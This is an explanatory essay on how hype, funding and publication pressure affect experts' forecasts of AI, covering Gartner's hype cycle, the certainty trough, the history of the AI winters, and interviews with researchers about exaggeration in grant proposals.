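# How hype, funding and publication pressure affect what experts expect of AI

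## What is hype, and how could it distort an expert's view of AI?

Governments, companies and the public take much of what they expect of artificial intelligence (AI) from the people who build and study it. A health ministry, for example, has to decide how many radiologists to train. A student who enters medical school in 2027 will not read scans unsupervised until the late 2030s, so the ministry has to predict what AI will be able to do with a chest X-ray by then, and whether hospitals will allow it. AI's present performance does not settle either question, and the ministry cannot wait to find out, so it asks AI researchers. The country may run short of radiologists if the researchers expect too much of AI, or spend a decade training people for work that machines do if they expect too little.

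The researchers he asks work amid heavy publicity, compete for grants and investment, and need publications to keep their careers going. Any of these pressures might bias their answers, and it is not obvious in which direction.

Hype here means claiming that a technology will do more, or do it sooner, than the evidence available at the time supports. Later events don't settle whether a claim was hype, because a reckless claim can come true by luck and a careful one can turn out wrong. Early in 2026 Elon Musk, whose businesses include the developer of the Grok models, told the investor Laurence Fink that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, used the remark to introduce an interview about hype. The remark may well be hype, but showing that would require examining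 the evidence Musk had when he made it. The outcome isn't known yet either, since the later of his two dates has not arrived.

Scholars often use the word more broadly. In *Technology hypes*, Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon say it suggests that attention and confidence rise and then fall, together with a suspicion that people are reacting inappropriately. They also identify urgency as a mark of hype, since people who hype a technology stress what their listeners will lose by waiting. The narrower definition has the advantage of assuming none of this. We can ask whether a particular claim went beyond the evidence without first deciding that a boom is under way or that it will end badly.

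Even so, forecasts and promises are hard to separate. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, distinguish expectations, which people hold before they have used a technology, from perceptions, which build on the experience of earlier users. Early on there are few users and few good measurements, so decisions depend mostly on expectations. These are also partly wishes, and Shi and Herniman cite a description of them as "wishful enactments of a desired future". That description comes from the sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about a technology's future attract money and effort and so change its development. For example, a confident forecast that AI will soon read scans may attract the investment that enables it to do so.

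### Whose expectations?

Expert anticipation is any judgement by specialists about a technology's future, whether given in a survey, panel, interview or individual forecast. It is a main input to technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely development and effects. Parliaments and ministries use technology assessment to inform public decisions.

The Delphi survey is a common way of collecting expert opinion. The organisers ask a panel of experts the same questions several times. After each round, the experts see the group's anonymous answers and can revise their own. For example, an expert who said 2045 and learns that half the panel said 2035 or earlier can move towards the others or stay put and explain why. Anonymity should make it easier for a junior member to disagree with a famous one, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

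AI experts need no license, and the label covers people who know quite different things. An academic researcher may follow the published literature closely but never use the strongest systems, which companies may keep private. A company researcher may work with those systems every day, but may also own shares in the employer and have signed a confidentiality agreement. Executives know the budgets and plans, but some have not trained a model in years, and part of their job is to reassure investors. Industry analysts talk to technology buyers and sellers, and sell advice to both.

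Which expert is better placed to answer therefore depends on the question. A company researcher is well placed to make a capability forecast, which predicts what AI systems will be able to do. An analyst or a hospital manager may know more when making a deployment forecast, which predicts whether hospitals will buy the systems, insurers will cover them and patients will accept them. The health ministry needs both forecasts. Closeness to the work also affects confidence. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough", in which people one step removed from making a technology doubt it less than either its makers or outsiders do.

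### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of how expectations change is a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, drew in 1995 for what was meant to be a single research note. Gartner sells technology research and advice, and its clients asked when she would update the curve. It became an annual product with more than a hundred versions for different fields.

The curve has five phases. At the innovation trigger, a breakthrough or demonstration draws attention, often before anyone has a usable product. Success stories then spread faster than news of failures until the technology reaches the peak of inflated expectations. In the trough of disillusionment, trials disappoint, interest falls and some suppliers go out of business. On the slope of enlightenment, the surviving suppliers improve their products and users learn what the technology is good for. On the plateau of productivity,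 mainstream adoption takes off. Fenn took inspiration for the names from John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, in which the pilgrim reaches his destination.

It is hard to say what the height of the curve measures. The axis is labelled "expectations", but Fenn's drawing joins two different curves: a bell-shaped one for early enthusiasm and its collapse, and an S-shaped one for the technology's performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Height therefore stands for people's hopes on the left and something closer to how well the technology works on the right. Shi and Herniman add that users of the model waver between treating height as expectation and treating it as visibility, meaning how much attention a technology gets. The two can move in opposite directions, as when a scandal over a failed product increases news coverage but lowers people's hopes.

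Gartner's analysts decide where a technology sits on the curve by weighing market forecasts, vendor briefings, conversations with clients and search trends, and by arguing with one another. They have no formula, and one of them called it a judgement call. The chart therefore reflects experts' expectations, is made by people whose employer sells it, and is open to the same pressures as any other forecast. For instance, analysts are reluctant to move a technology backwards because that looks like admitting a mistake. They have still done so with edge AI (AI that runs on local devices rather than in a distant data centre) and cloud AI services, which moved forward on the 2023 chart for AI and back in 2024.

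The chart's purpose has also changed. Pollock and Williams, who study innovation at the University of Edinburgh, describe the change in *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of their book *After Hype*. They write that Fenn first offered the curve as a warning to buyers, and that it later became a guide to timing an investment, with the trough recast as a possible time to invest. Gartner now tells clients that the method gives a view of how a technology "will evolve over time", which is a checkable claim that the method can forecast.

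Checks of the full curve have found problems with it. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, reviewed Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, solar cells and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's treatment with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised the method and asked Gartner to base it on a mathematical model, so that data would determine a technology's position on the curve. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases, which should have favoured it, and also found mismatches. They suggested keeping the idea of hype and noting peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of a technology's life,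 without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". It found that how well a field copes with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interact. For example, a single product might fail while belief in the field's broader promise survives, so researchers can still raise money on that promise.

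Some evidence does support the hype cycle. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three fuels it covered. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the evidence for hype cycles mixed, but its preliminary simulations produce an overshoot in expectations once media attention amplifies people's response to a technology's performance. Such simulations show that ordinary feedback could cause a rise and fall in expectations, but not how often it does.

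*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024) traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of despondency never climb out. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, only about half ever reach the trough.

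All these tests use indirect measures of expectation. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that few studies have checked the model systematically against real-time data, and that measures such as web traffic or event attendance often miss what people felt and expected at the time. The studies so far leave much of the curve unsupported, though better measurement might support more of it.

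Many technologies do go through overshoot followed by disappointment. The rest of the curve is closer to metaphor: the fixed order of phases, the promised recovery, and the suggestion that an observer can tell from the middle where a technology stands. Even the word "cycle" is loose, since the curve never returns to its start. Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, called the model a "folk theory". Bareis and colleagues repeat that description, pointing out that the model looks scientific but lacks validation. So the health ministry official can learn almost nothing about radiology in 2038 from the claim that "AI is at the peak". Researchers can expect too little of a technology even when public excitement about it is at its height.

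### Four ways to bend an expert's answer

Suppose one of the people the official consults is Marta, a university researcher who trains AI systems to read scans. In private, she says there is a 40% chance that by 2030 an AI system will read all routine scans in an ordinary hospital as reliably as a specialist. Publicity, money and the need to publish can affect what she says, what she believes, what evidence reaches her, and whether anyone hears her.

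Pressure can change what Marta says without changing what she believes. In a grant application, she writes that her project will deliver such a system by 2030. Her private estimate is still 40%, but the form has no room for it, and she thinks her rivals will promise at least as much. A month later, she speaks to a hall of radiologists, whose cooperation she needs for data, and assures them that AI will only ever assist them. This time the pressure pushes her claim down, and again she doesn't mention her 40% estimate.

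Bareis and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Cynthia Selin, report that scientists readily reject certain visions of the future among their own colleagues, yet use the same visions to win funding or legitimacy from politicians. Start-up founders seem even less committed to their public claims. Michelle Venetucci of Yale University did fieldwork in Silicon Valley between 2022 and 2024, which she describes in a conference paper included in Galanos and Belsunces's *Critical Hype Studies* (2025). She watched founders in AI and cryptocurrency change their stories repeatedly as they looked for a product that would fit a growing market and investors' current interests. She calls the hyped claims "weakly held beliefs" and attributes them more to how venture capital works than to any vision of the future. She studied a small number of companies, and founders are not academics, but her findings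 are a reason not to assume that people who exaggerate in public believe the exaggeration themselves.

An expert's claims can still change what she believes. Marta wins the grant, hires three students with it and spends her days with people who talk as though 2030 were certain. After a year she honestly says 60%, although no new result justifies the change. Shi and Herniman cite an argument from organisation research that rhetoric shapes the speaker's judgement as well as the listener's, which would explain her shift. Gartner's analysts, whose job is to resist vendors' enthusiasm, notice this tendency in themselves. One remarked that it is human nature to think the things you study are more advanced than they are. Expectations can also fall. If Marta had built her career on an older method that the new systems were making obsolete, or started out in an AI winter (a period when AI funding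 and interest fell after disappointed expectations), she might just as honestly say 20%. An anonymous survey would still record the 60% or the 20%, because she would be reporting what she believes.

Even a level-headed Marta could misjudge AI if the results she reads are unrepresentative. Say ten hospitals try out an AI system and it works well in four. All four of those hospitals publish their results, but only one of the other six does. Marta finds five reports, four of them favourable, and concludes that the system works in 80% of hospitals, when the true figure is 40%. She has made no error of reasoning. This is a selection effect, a distortion that comes from which results reach the observer. Selection effects can also make her estimate too low, if a company has a much better system that it has not released or if the journals she relies on take a year to print a result. Marta is then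 judging AI by systems that are no longer the best.

Hype can also affect which experts get asked. The official has room for six witnesses. He finds Marta because a newspaper quoted the line about 2030 from her grant announcement. The article left out her colleague, who had told the same reporter that he did not know and that it might be 2040. Even if every AI researcher in the country held a sound view and stated it frankly, a panel chosen from press cuttings would lean towards early dates. A different official, worried about a quarrel with the radiologists' association, might choose six senior doubters and get a panel that leans towards late dates. Andreu Belsunces, a sociologist whom Hendrix interviewed, makes the general point that people differ in their access to platforms, the legitimacy others grant them, and their power to influence what regulators and funders think. Critics of technology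 also compete for attention. Bareis and colleagues mention the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for a kind of criticism that he regards as an academic business model. Such criticism can leave inflated claims about a technology's powers unchallenged and merely replace hope with alarm.

These distortions can add up or cancel out, so correcting for them by instinct is risky. An official who has heard that researchers exaggerate may add ten years to whatever forecast Marta gives him. But if she has been judging AI by last year's systems, her private 40% may be too low, and the inflated claim in her grant application may be more accurate than her honest opinion. Adding ten years would then move his estimate in the wrong direction.

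Distinguishing the four requires different evidence for each. Researchers can test whether pressure changes what experts say by comparing the same people's public statements with their anonymous answers. It is harder to test whether pressure changes what experts sincerely believe. The best available comparison is probably between experts who have seen the same results but have different stakes in whether a forecast is believed. Detecting lopsided evidence requires finding the unpublished trials, and learning whether the loudest experts are typical requires surveying experts whom reporters did not contact.

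## Did promises cause AI's earlier booms and busts?

AI researchers have made dated promises to funders since the 1950s, so the field's history is one way to check the effects of such promises. In the usual story, researchers promise too much, funders pay, the results disappoint, and the funders leave. Most accounts count two AI winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 through the 1990s. The story fits the second winter fairly well but the first badly, because much of the money in the first disappeared for other reasons and the field kept growing without it.

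### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts affect the present, whether or not they come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, draw on Harro van Lente, who saw a technological promise as a kind of unspoken contract that can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". In his account, promises then turn into requirements, hence the title of one of his studies, "From Promises to Requirement".

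Suppose the head of a laboratory tells a defence ministry that a computer will translate Russian physics papers within five years. At first this is only an opinion. Then an official secures a budget for machine translation and repeats the five-year estimate to his superiors. Other laboratories apply for the same money and cannot easily promise less. The ministry turns the forecast into milestones that the laboratory must meet, such as a certain accuracy by the third year, and the laboratory hires people to do the work. If its head now concludes that the job will take twenty years, saying so would put his staff out of work and embarrass the official who backed him.

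Unmet promises can lead to bigger ones. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, recalled that AI researchers who had fallen short of their first promises to the Pentagon's research agency felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. Patrick Winston, the director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a similar admission in 1982, quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) review of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Winston said that when funding had been hard to get, he and other researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A shortage of money may therefore produce as much exaggeration as a boom does.

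People who make promises about a technology may face little restraint. Brown and Michael point out that an entrepreneur gains as soon as expectations raise a company's share price, while investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the harm if the technology later fails. By then the entrepreneur may have moved on to something newer.

All this makes it plausible that promises bring in money, but it's hard to show that they do. A funder who already wants a technology will welcome any promise that justifies paying for it. To blame a bust on promises, we would also have to show that funders left because they were disappointed, and would have stayed if researchers had promised less.

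### The certainty trough

Some people who hear these promises are also better placed than others to judge them. Donald MacKenzie developed the idea of the certainty trough in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who built and tested guidance systems knew how many assumptions lay behind a stated accuracy. Officials who planned around the figure had less reason to question it than the engineers or the supporters of a rival weapon, such as the bomber.

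MacKenzie drew this as a curve of uncertainty against distance from where the knowledge is made. Uncertainty is high among the makers, falls among committed users, and rises again among people who reject the programme or back an alternative. He called the dip in the middle the certainty trough. If the pattern holds for AI, researchers will doubt their systems because they watch them fail, the managers and funders one step away will be the most confident, and outsiders will be sceptical, often for moral, political or economic reasons.

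Brown and Michael looked for the pattern in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. In the early 1990s one of the main British companies in the field expected clinical trials in 1996. The people Brown and Michael interviewed several years later mostly agreed that those hopes had been naive, but disagreed about whether stem cells would disappoint in the same way. A biotechnology researcher thought stem cells would hit the "same brick walls". A kidney surgeon, who was closer to a user of stem-cell research than a producer of it, expected fewer obstacles. The contrast fits the trough, but Brown and Michael call their evidence a small snapshot, and the interviewees were judging xenotransplantation in hindsight.

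Brown and Michael's interviews also raised a problem for the theory, because scientists close to the work often make very strong claims when they need investment. They answer that a scientist can doubt the results as a researcher and rely on them as an entrepreneur. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because we can always say that a confident scientist was speaking as an entrepreneur.

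### What the founders of AI predicted

Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He expected that by then computers would also have proved an important new theorem and composed music that critics valued. The chess prediction took forty years to come true.

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many people quote this sentence from his 1965 book, and it has become a standard example of AI hype. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage he said that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including work on rough ground and face-to-face service. But people could keep that advantage even if machines were able to do every job, because the machines could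 be more useful elsewhere. The passage therefore qualifies Simon's forecast of which jobs would be automated, but not his forecast of what machines would be able to do. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), quotes another statement by Simon from 1960, that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations".

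Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The most extreme prediction attributed to him is much less reliably sourced. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that Darrach had invented quotations and described demonstrations that never took place. The article also contained basic errors, including a misspelling of the robot's name and "Ronald" as Alan Turing's first name.

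Minsky later said that he had believed in "realism" at the time and had agreed with a colleague, John McCarthy, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his views as more cautious than they were. A better guide is a 1968 press release for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which Minsky predicted machines of roughly human intelligence in 30 years. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis (Galanos, 2023), cites the release via the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Minsky was very optimistic, but he probably didn't cut his estimate from decades to a few years within two years, as the *Life* quotation would require.

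Simon and Minsky don't fit the certainty trough, because they were among the people closest to the work and also among the most confident. One explanation is that they needed funding, but not every optimist was raising money. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had no AI laboratory to support, guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design better machines would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. A simpler explanation is that the founders had not yet met the difficulties that make researchers cautious. Many of them believed that whatever made a person good at chess would also explain the rest of human thought, so a chess program looked like a large step towards general intelligence. If that was their reason, their forecasts were sincere but wrong in the same direction, and averaging them would not have helped.

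The perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt built with money from the US Navy, fits the trough better. Rosenblatt made the ambitious claim that it "may eventually" learn, make decisions and translate languages. The Navy went much further. As The Conversation recounts, *The New York Times* reported in 1958 that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to machines that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

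### How far the optimism spread

Plenty of well-informed people disagreed with Simon and Minsky at the time. Claude Shannon, who had helped propose the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, said in 1961 that tasks such as language translation might need a kind of computer that did not yet exist. In 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At the 1961 meeting, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Pierce, who said he was no computer expert, replied that he was "not at all converted" and asked how long he would have to wait.

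In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was wrong, since no such machine existed by 1992, but the largest group expected one only after 2022. We don't know from this survey what the same people would have said in 1960, before a decade of setbacks.

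Most early AI papers gave no forecast. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write their views down. If so, the surviving predictions overrepresent the optimists. Later writers chose from those predictions, and a bold one that failed makes a better story than a scientist saying that he did not know. The official's panel of witnesses, picked from press cuttings, has the same kind of selection effect.

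Larger collections of predictions have a milder form of the same problem. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and both groups most often chose a date 15 to 25 years away. Muehlhauser examined a related collection of 65 forecasts and found that only five came from the first AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists that had formed in the 1990s, and 23 came from one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from a sample that people had gathered largely through their own social networks.

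The famous quotations show that some of the most prominent people in AI made wildly optimistic claims in public, where funders could hear them. They don't show that most researchers agreed, or that the claims persuaded anyone to fund AI. Muehlhauser guesses that a newcomer who spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists, might easily have believed them. He thinks someone who spent more than 40 hours trying to forecast progress, as an analyst for a big funder might have done, would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

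### Machine translation and the Lighthill report

Machine translation was the first part of AI to lose its funding. In the late 1940s the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested treating a Russian article as English written in a strange code, which a computer might decipher. A 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM led to headlines about a robot brain, although it covered only 49 selected sentences and a vocabulary of 250 words. Researchers predicted that breakthroughs were close, and US military and intelligence agencies paid for the work because they wanted to read Soviet science.

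By 1964 the sponsors had grown worried and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce, whom McCarthy and Minsky had failed to convert. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. US funding dried up after about $20 million had been spent. Researchers had promised too much, but the committee's case also rested on a comparison with human translators, who were available and cost less. The sponsors could have made that comparison even if researchers had promised nothing. The damage did not spread to AI as a whole, and in 1969 the first international AI conference drew more than 600 people.

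Broken promises played a more direct part in Britain. In 1972 the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, to review AI research, and it published his report the next year. Lighthill supported two parts of the field, practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain. He opposed a third, which included building robots and was meant to join the other two in a general science of machine intelligence. He wrote that in no part of the field had discoveries "produced the major impact that was then promised". This was the last step in van Lente's sequence, since a reviewer was now judging researchers' work by the forecast they had offered to win support.

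Lighthill also gave a technical reason for the failure, which he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among 30 options at each step has 900 possible sequences to consider after two steps and about 590 trillion after ten. Methods that worked on a toy problem could therefore be useless on a real one, and a faster computer would help only a little. McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised this from the beginning.

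According to a standard textbook, the British government used Lighthill's report to end support for AI at all but two universities. Geoffrey Hinton, who was studying neural networks at Edinburgh, could not find a job after his doctorate and left for the United States. Disappointment was only part of the cause. Haigh writes that the council wanted the report in order to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Jim Howe, who worked there, recalled that the council had heard about bitter quarrels among the laboratory's senior staff. If the Edinburgh researchers had got on better, they might have kept their money despite the same unkept promises.

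### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

In the United States, promises had less to do with why AI research gained or lost funding. During the 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department, supported a few well-connected laboratories without formal competition. It required no specific deliverables and asked for hardly any detailed promises. Allen Newell, Simon's long-time collaborator, recalled that they had told ARPA only in general terms what they planned. Once the grant arrived, he said, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

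The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited military research money to projects with "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Haigh dates the decisive restriction to 1973 and traces it to fears during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university research. Congress would have had that reason to act even if AI had met every forecast. The new rules also led ARPA to make promises about AI, the reverse of the usual story, in which promises led to the cut. Larry Roberts, who had run the agency's computing office, wrote that its submissions to Congress emphasised AI's "possible impact" rather than its theory.

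Haigh goes further and argues that the first AI winter did not happen. He counted the members of the main special-interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery, the US computing society. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common throughout the decade in a large collection of books. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the years from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

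These figures show that interest in AI kept growing, but they are weaker evidence about funding, since joining a society costs little and a researcher can stay a member after losing a grant. Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories, which had received most of the military funding, may have suffered. He adds that people from those laboratories were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their experience of the decade may have been mistaken for the whole field's. AI seems to have faced a funding crisis in the 1970s in Britain and at a few famous American laboratories, while growing almost everywhere else.

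Haigh denies the winter, but in a later column, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM), he still calls disappointment the main theme of AI's history before its recent revival, apart from a brief boom in the 1980s.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

That boom started from a real success. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviews the specialist, writes down rules and runs them on test cases. The engineer traces each mistake to the rule that caused it and asks the specialist what to change. The best-known commercial system, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer order required. It began with 480 rules. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

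The promises came when people generalised from such cases. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and former student of Simon, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional's decisions. He had co-founded three companies, so he had a large stake in being believed. By one textbook's account, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Feigenbaum's promise was still narrower than those the founders had made. Muehlhauser found only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and concluded that the excitement was mostly about useful, specialised programs.

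Governments joined in because of Japan, whose trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and hold a conversation. Feigenbaum told the US Congress that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and called for a national response. He and the writer Pamela McCorduck made the same case in a book that, by her estimate, sold about half a million copies worldwide, including unauthorised ones. Britain launched the Alvey programme, and European governments jointly launched ESPRIT. The Pentagon's agency, by then called DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years.

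Officials could use the alarm without believing it. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Japan would dominate computing as it had cars and stereos. But the threat gave him what the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Galanos quotes, called a "potential political lever" for new money. Funding followed the promise in this case, but partly because the promise suited people who already wanted to spend.

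Strategic Computing also turned a promise into a requirement, almost literally. Its planners began with military applications, including a self-driving vehicle, and worked out what the software would have to do. From the software they derived requirements for the computers, and from the computers, requirements for the chips. An earlier planning document had admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody could schedule, so the managers had to plan around inventions that did not yet exist.

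At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years. He described a possible disaster in which Strategic Computing collapsed, Japan gave up, every start-up failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects to keep getting grants. Some of his colleagues already called this an "AI winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, and hoped that researchers could prevent it by restraining themselves and educating the public. This fits the certainty trough fairly well, since experienced researchers had doubts while companies and agencies one step away from the research invested heavily. Feigenbaum fits less neatly, because he both developed AI systems and promoted them.

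Much of McDermott's scenario came true. Haigh describes the collapse in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and soon shifted its focus to high-performance computing. The Fifth Generation project ended without reaching its original goals, although McCorduck credits it with training a generation of young Japanese scientists. Companies found that programs meant to replace scarce experts required hiring other experts to maintain them. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few firms could afford anything similar.

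Other causes had little to do with promises. The Reagan administration was cutting budgets. Several start-ups sold expensive computers designed to run LISP, the programming language most American AI researchers used, and that market collapsed in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the job.

Haigh compares AI with relational databases, which also began as bold ideas of disputed practicality and were also sold by university-linked start-ups. But the databases worked well enough for ordinary companies to use, and one of the start-ups became Oracle. Haigh adds that overoptimistic predictions about computer graphics and scientific computing eventually came true as well. Ambitious promises were common across computing, so they can't by themselves explain AI's bust. The expert-system companies failed mainly because their customers could not keep the products working, and the earlier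 promises made the decline longer and more public.

### What happened to the work and the hype

Galanos argues that the idea of an AI winter is misleading, because AI is a bundle of techniques and specialists did not all stop or start together. When the name "AI" became a liability, researchers described the same sort of work in other words. Britain's Alvey programme, for example, funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Lighthill himself called the programme's recommendations in this area "exactly right" because they served industry and made no grand claim about machine intelligence. Neural-network researchers, too, developed many of the methods behind today's AI without calling them AI.

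On this account, hype also moves from one social group to another rather than simply fading. In the late 1970s, when British laboratories were short of money, a philosopher, an art curator and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter all published books about AI for wider audiences, and Hofstadter's won a Pulitzer Prize. After 2000, people writing about superhuman machines kept the field's grand ambitions in circulation, while many engineers avoided the term "AI".

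The evidence that work continued throughout is strong. Alvey's funding and the neural-network papers are documented, and McDermott had predicted years earlier that projects would be renamed. But people would not have renamed their projects if the old name had still attracted grants, so the renaming is also evidence that funders had turned against something. The evidence that hype moves elsewhere is weaker. A few successful books show that some people stayed enthusiastic, but not that the enthusiasm funders lost had moved to them. Haigh's counts show that by 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak. If the excitement had moved, much of it had left AI altogether, perhaps for the internet.

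Organisations have their own reasons to prefer one version of this history. According to Galanos, DARPA has in more recent years presented its support for AI as "sustained investments", but its cuts appear in most accounts of the winters, and researchers who lost their grants remember the history differently.

The renaming also hid promising work from people who trusted the established experts. The leading AI textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s covered only programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, which soon became one of the two most popular, saying that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had all failed. Three years later, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation, a method for training neural networks that researchers still use. A student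 who asked the field's main authorities in 1983 which approach had a future would have heard too much about expert systems and almost nothing about neural networks, which eventually became the dominant approach.

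## What do AI researchers say about hype in their own work?

Winston and Moravec were looking back when they described the pressure to exaggerate, while social scientists since 2017 have questioned AI researchers during a funding boom. These researchers generally complain about hype, and some admit adding to it because they need funds.

### Exaggerating to win money

Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019, when investors and governments were returning to the field. The specialists said that hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to convince investors and secure funds.

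Some of the 25 researchers had what Galanos calls a "romantic" wish to advance AI as a science. Others treated the hype as an opportunity and adjusted their interests and proposals to fit government funding strategies. They could do that without saying anything false. For example, a statistician who has always predicted hospital admissions can call the same work AI and win an AI grant to continue it. An official who counts AI grants will then overestimate the field's growth.

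In *Beyond the hype* (2023), De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues found a similar mixture of distrust and dependence in health care. Between February and August 2020, they interviewed 30 people who developed or used AI and robots: 18 scientists, four clinicians, and eight others, including heads of IT companies and people from non-profit care organisations. One senior scientist, who had spent a whole career studying robots for social care, still did not fully trust them and advised, "do not believe the hype, pay human carers more".

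Another mid-career interviewee also studied robots that keep older people company or remind them to take their medicine. This scientist called the hype a "marketing gimmick, a lot of the time" and admitted that the project was well funded because of it, but thought that digital pathology, in which software helps to examine tissue samples, had more to offer patients.

Attention can also help a field that people have unfairly ignored. A senior scientist in rehabilitation recalled working in hospital basements because few people cared about disabled patients. Robotic limbs and exoskeletons then made the field fashionable, and the scientist said "now we're the front-facing". The patients probably deserved more attention, even if the robots didn't deserve all the excitement.

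Scientists' attitudes seemed to vary with career stage. Early-career scientists applying for major grants felt they had to show the promise of their systems and were especially afraid of another AI winter. Senior scientists with funding or permanent jobs were more openly sceptical. De Togni and colleagues classed nearly two thirds of their interviewees as elite scientists, based on their publications and media work, and found this group slightly more pessimistic about the technology than the rest.

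The senior researchers may have been saying what everyone privately thought, since a professor with tenure risks little by calling a robot disappointing. Or they may have held different beliefs from their colleagues, perhaps because they had seen earlier booms fail, and those beliefs could be too pessimistic. We can't tell which explanation is right from interviews that record each person's view only once. The sample was also small, and the team found people partly through the contacts of earlier interviewees, who may have recommended colleagues with similar opinions.

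### How much an admission reveals

These admissions are fairly good evidence that exaggeration happens. Researchers gain little by telling a sociologist that they inflated a grant proposal, and they have some reason to keep quiet. Many of the 25 specialists said they do it, so the practice is unlikely to be confined to a few unscrupulous people.

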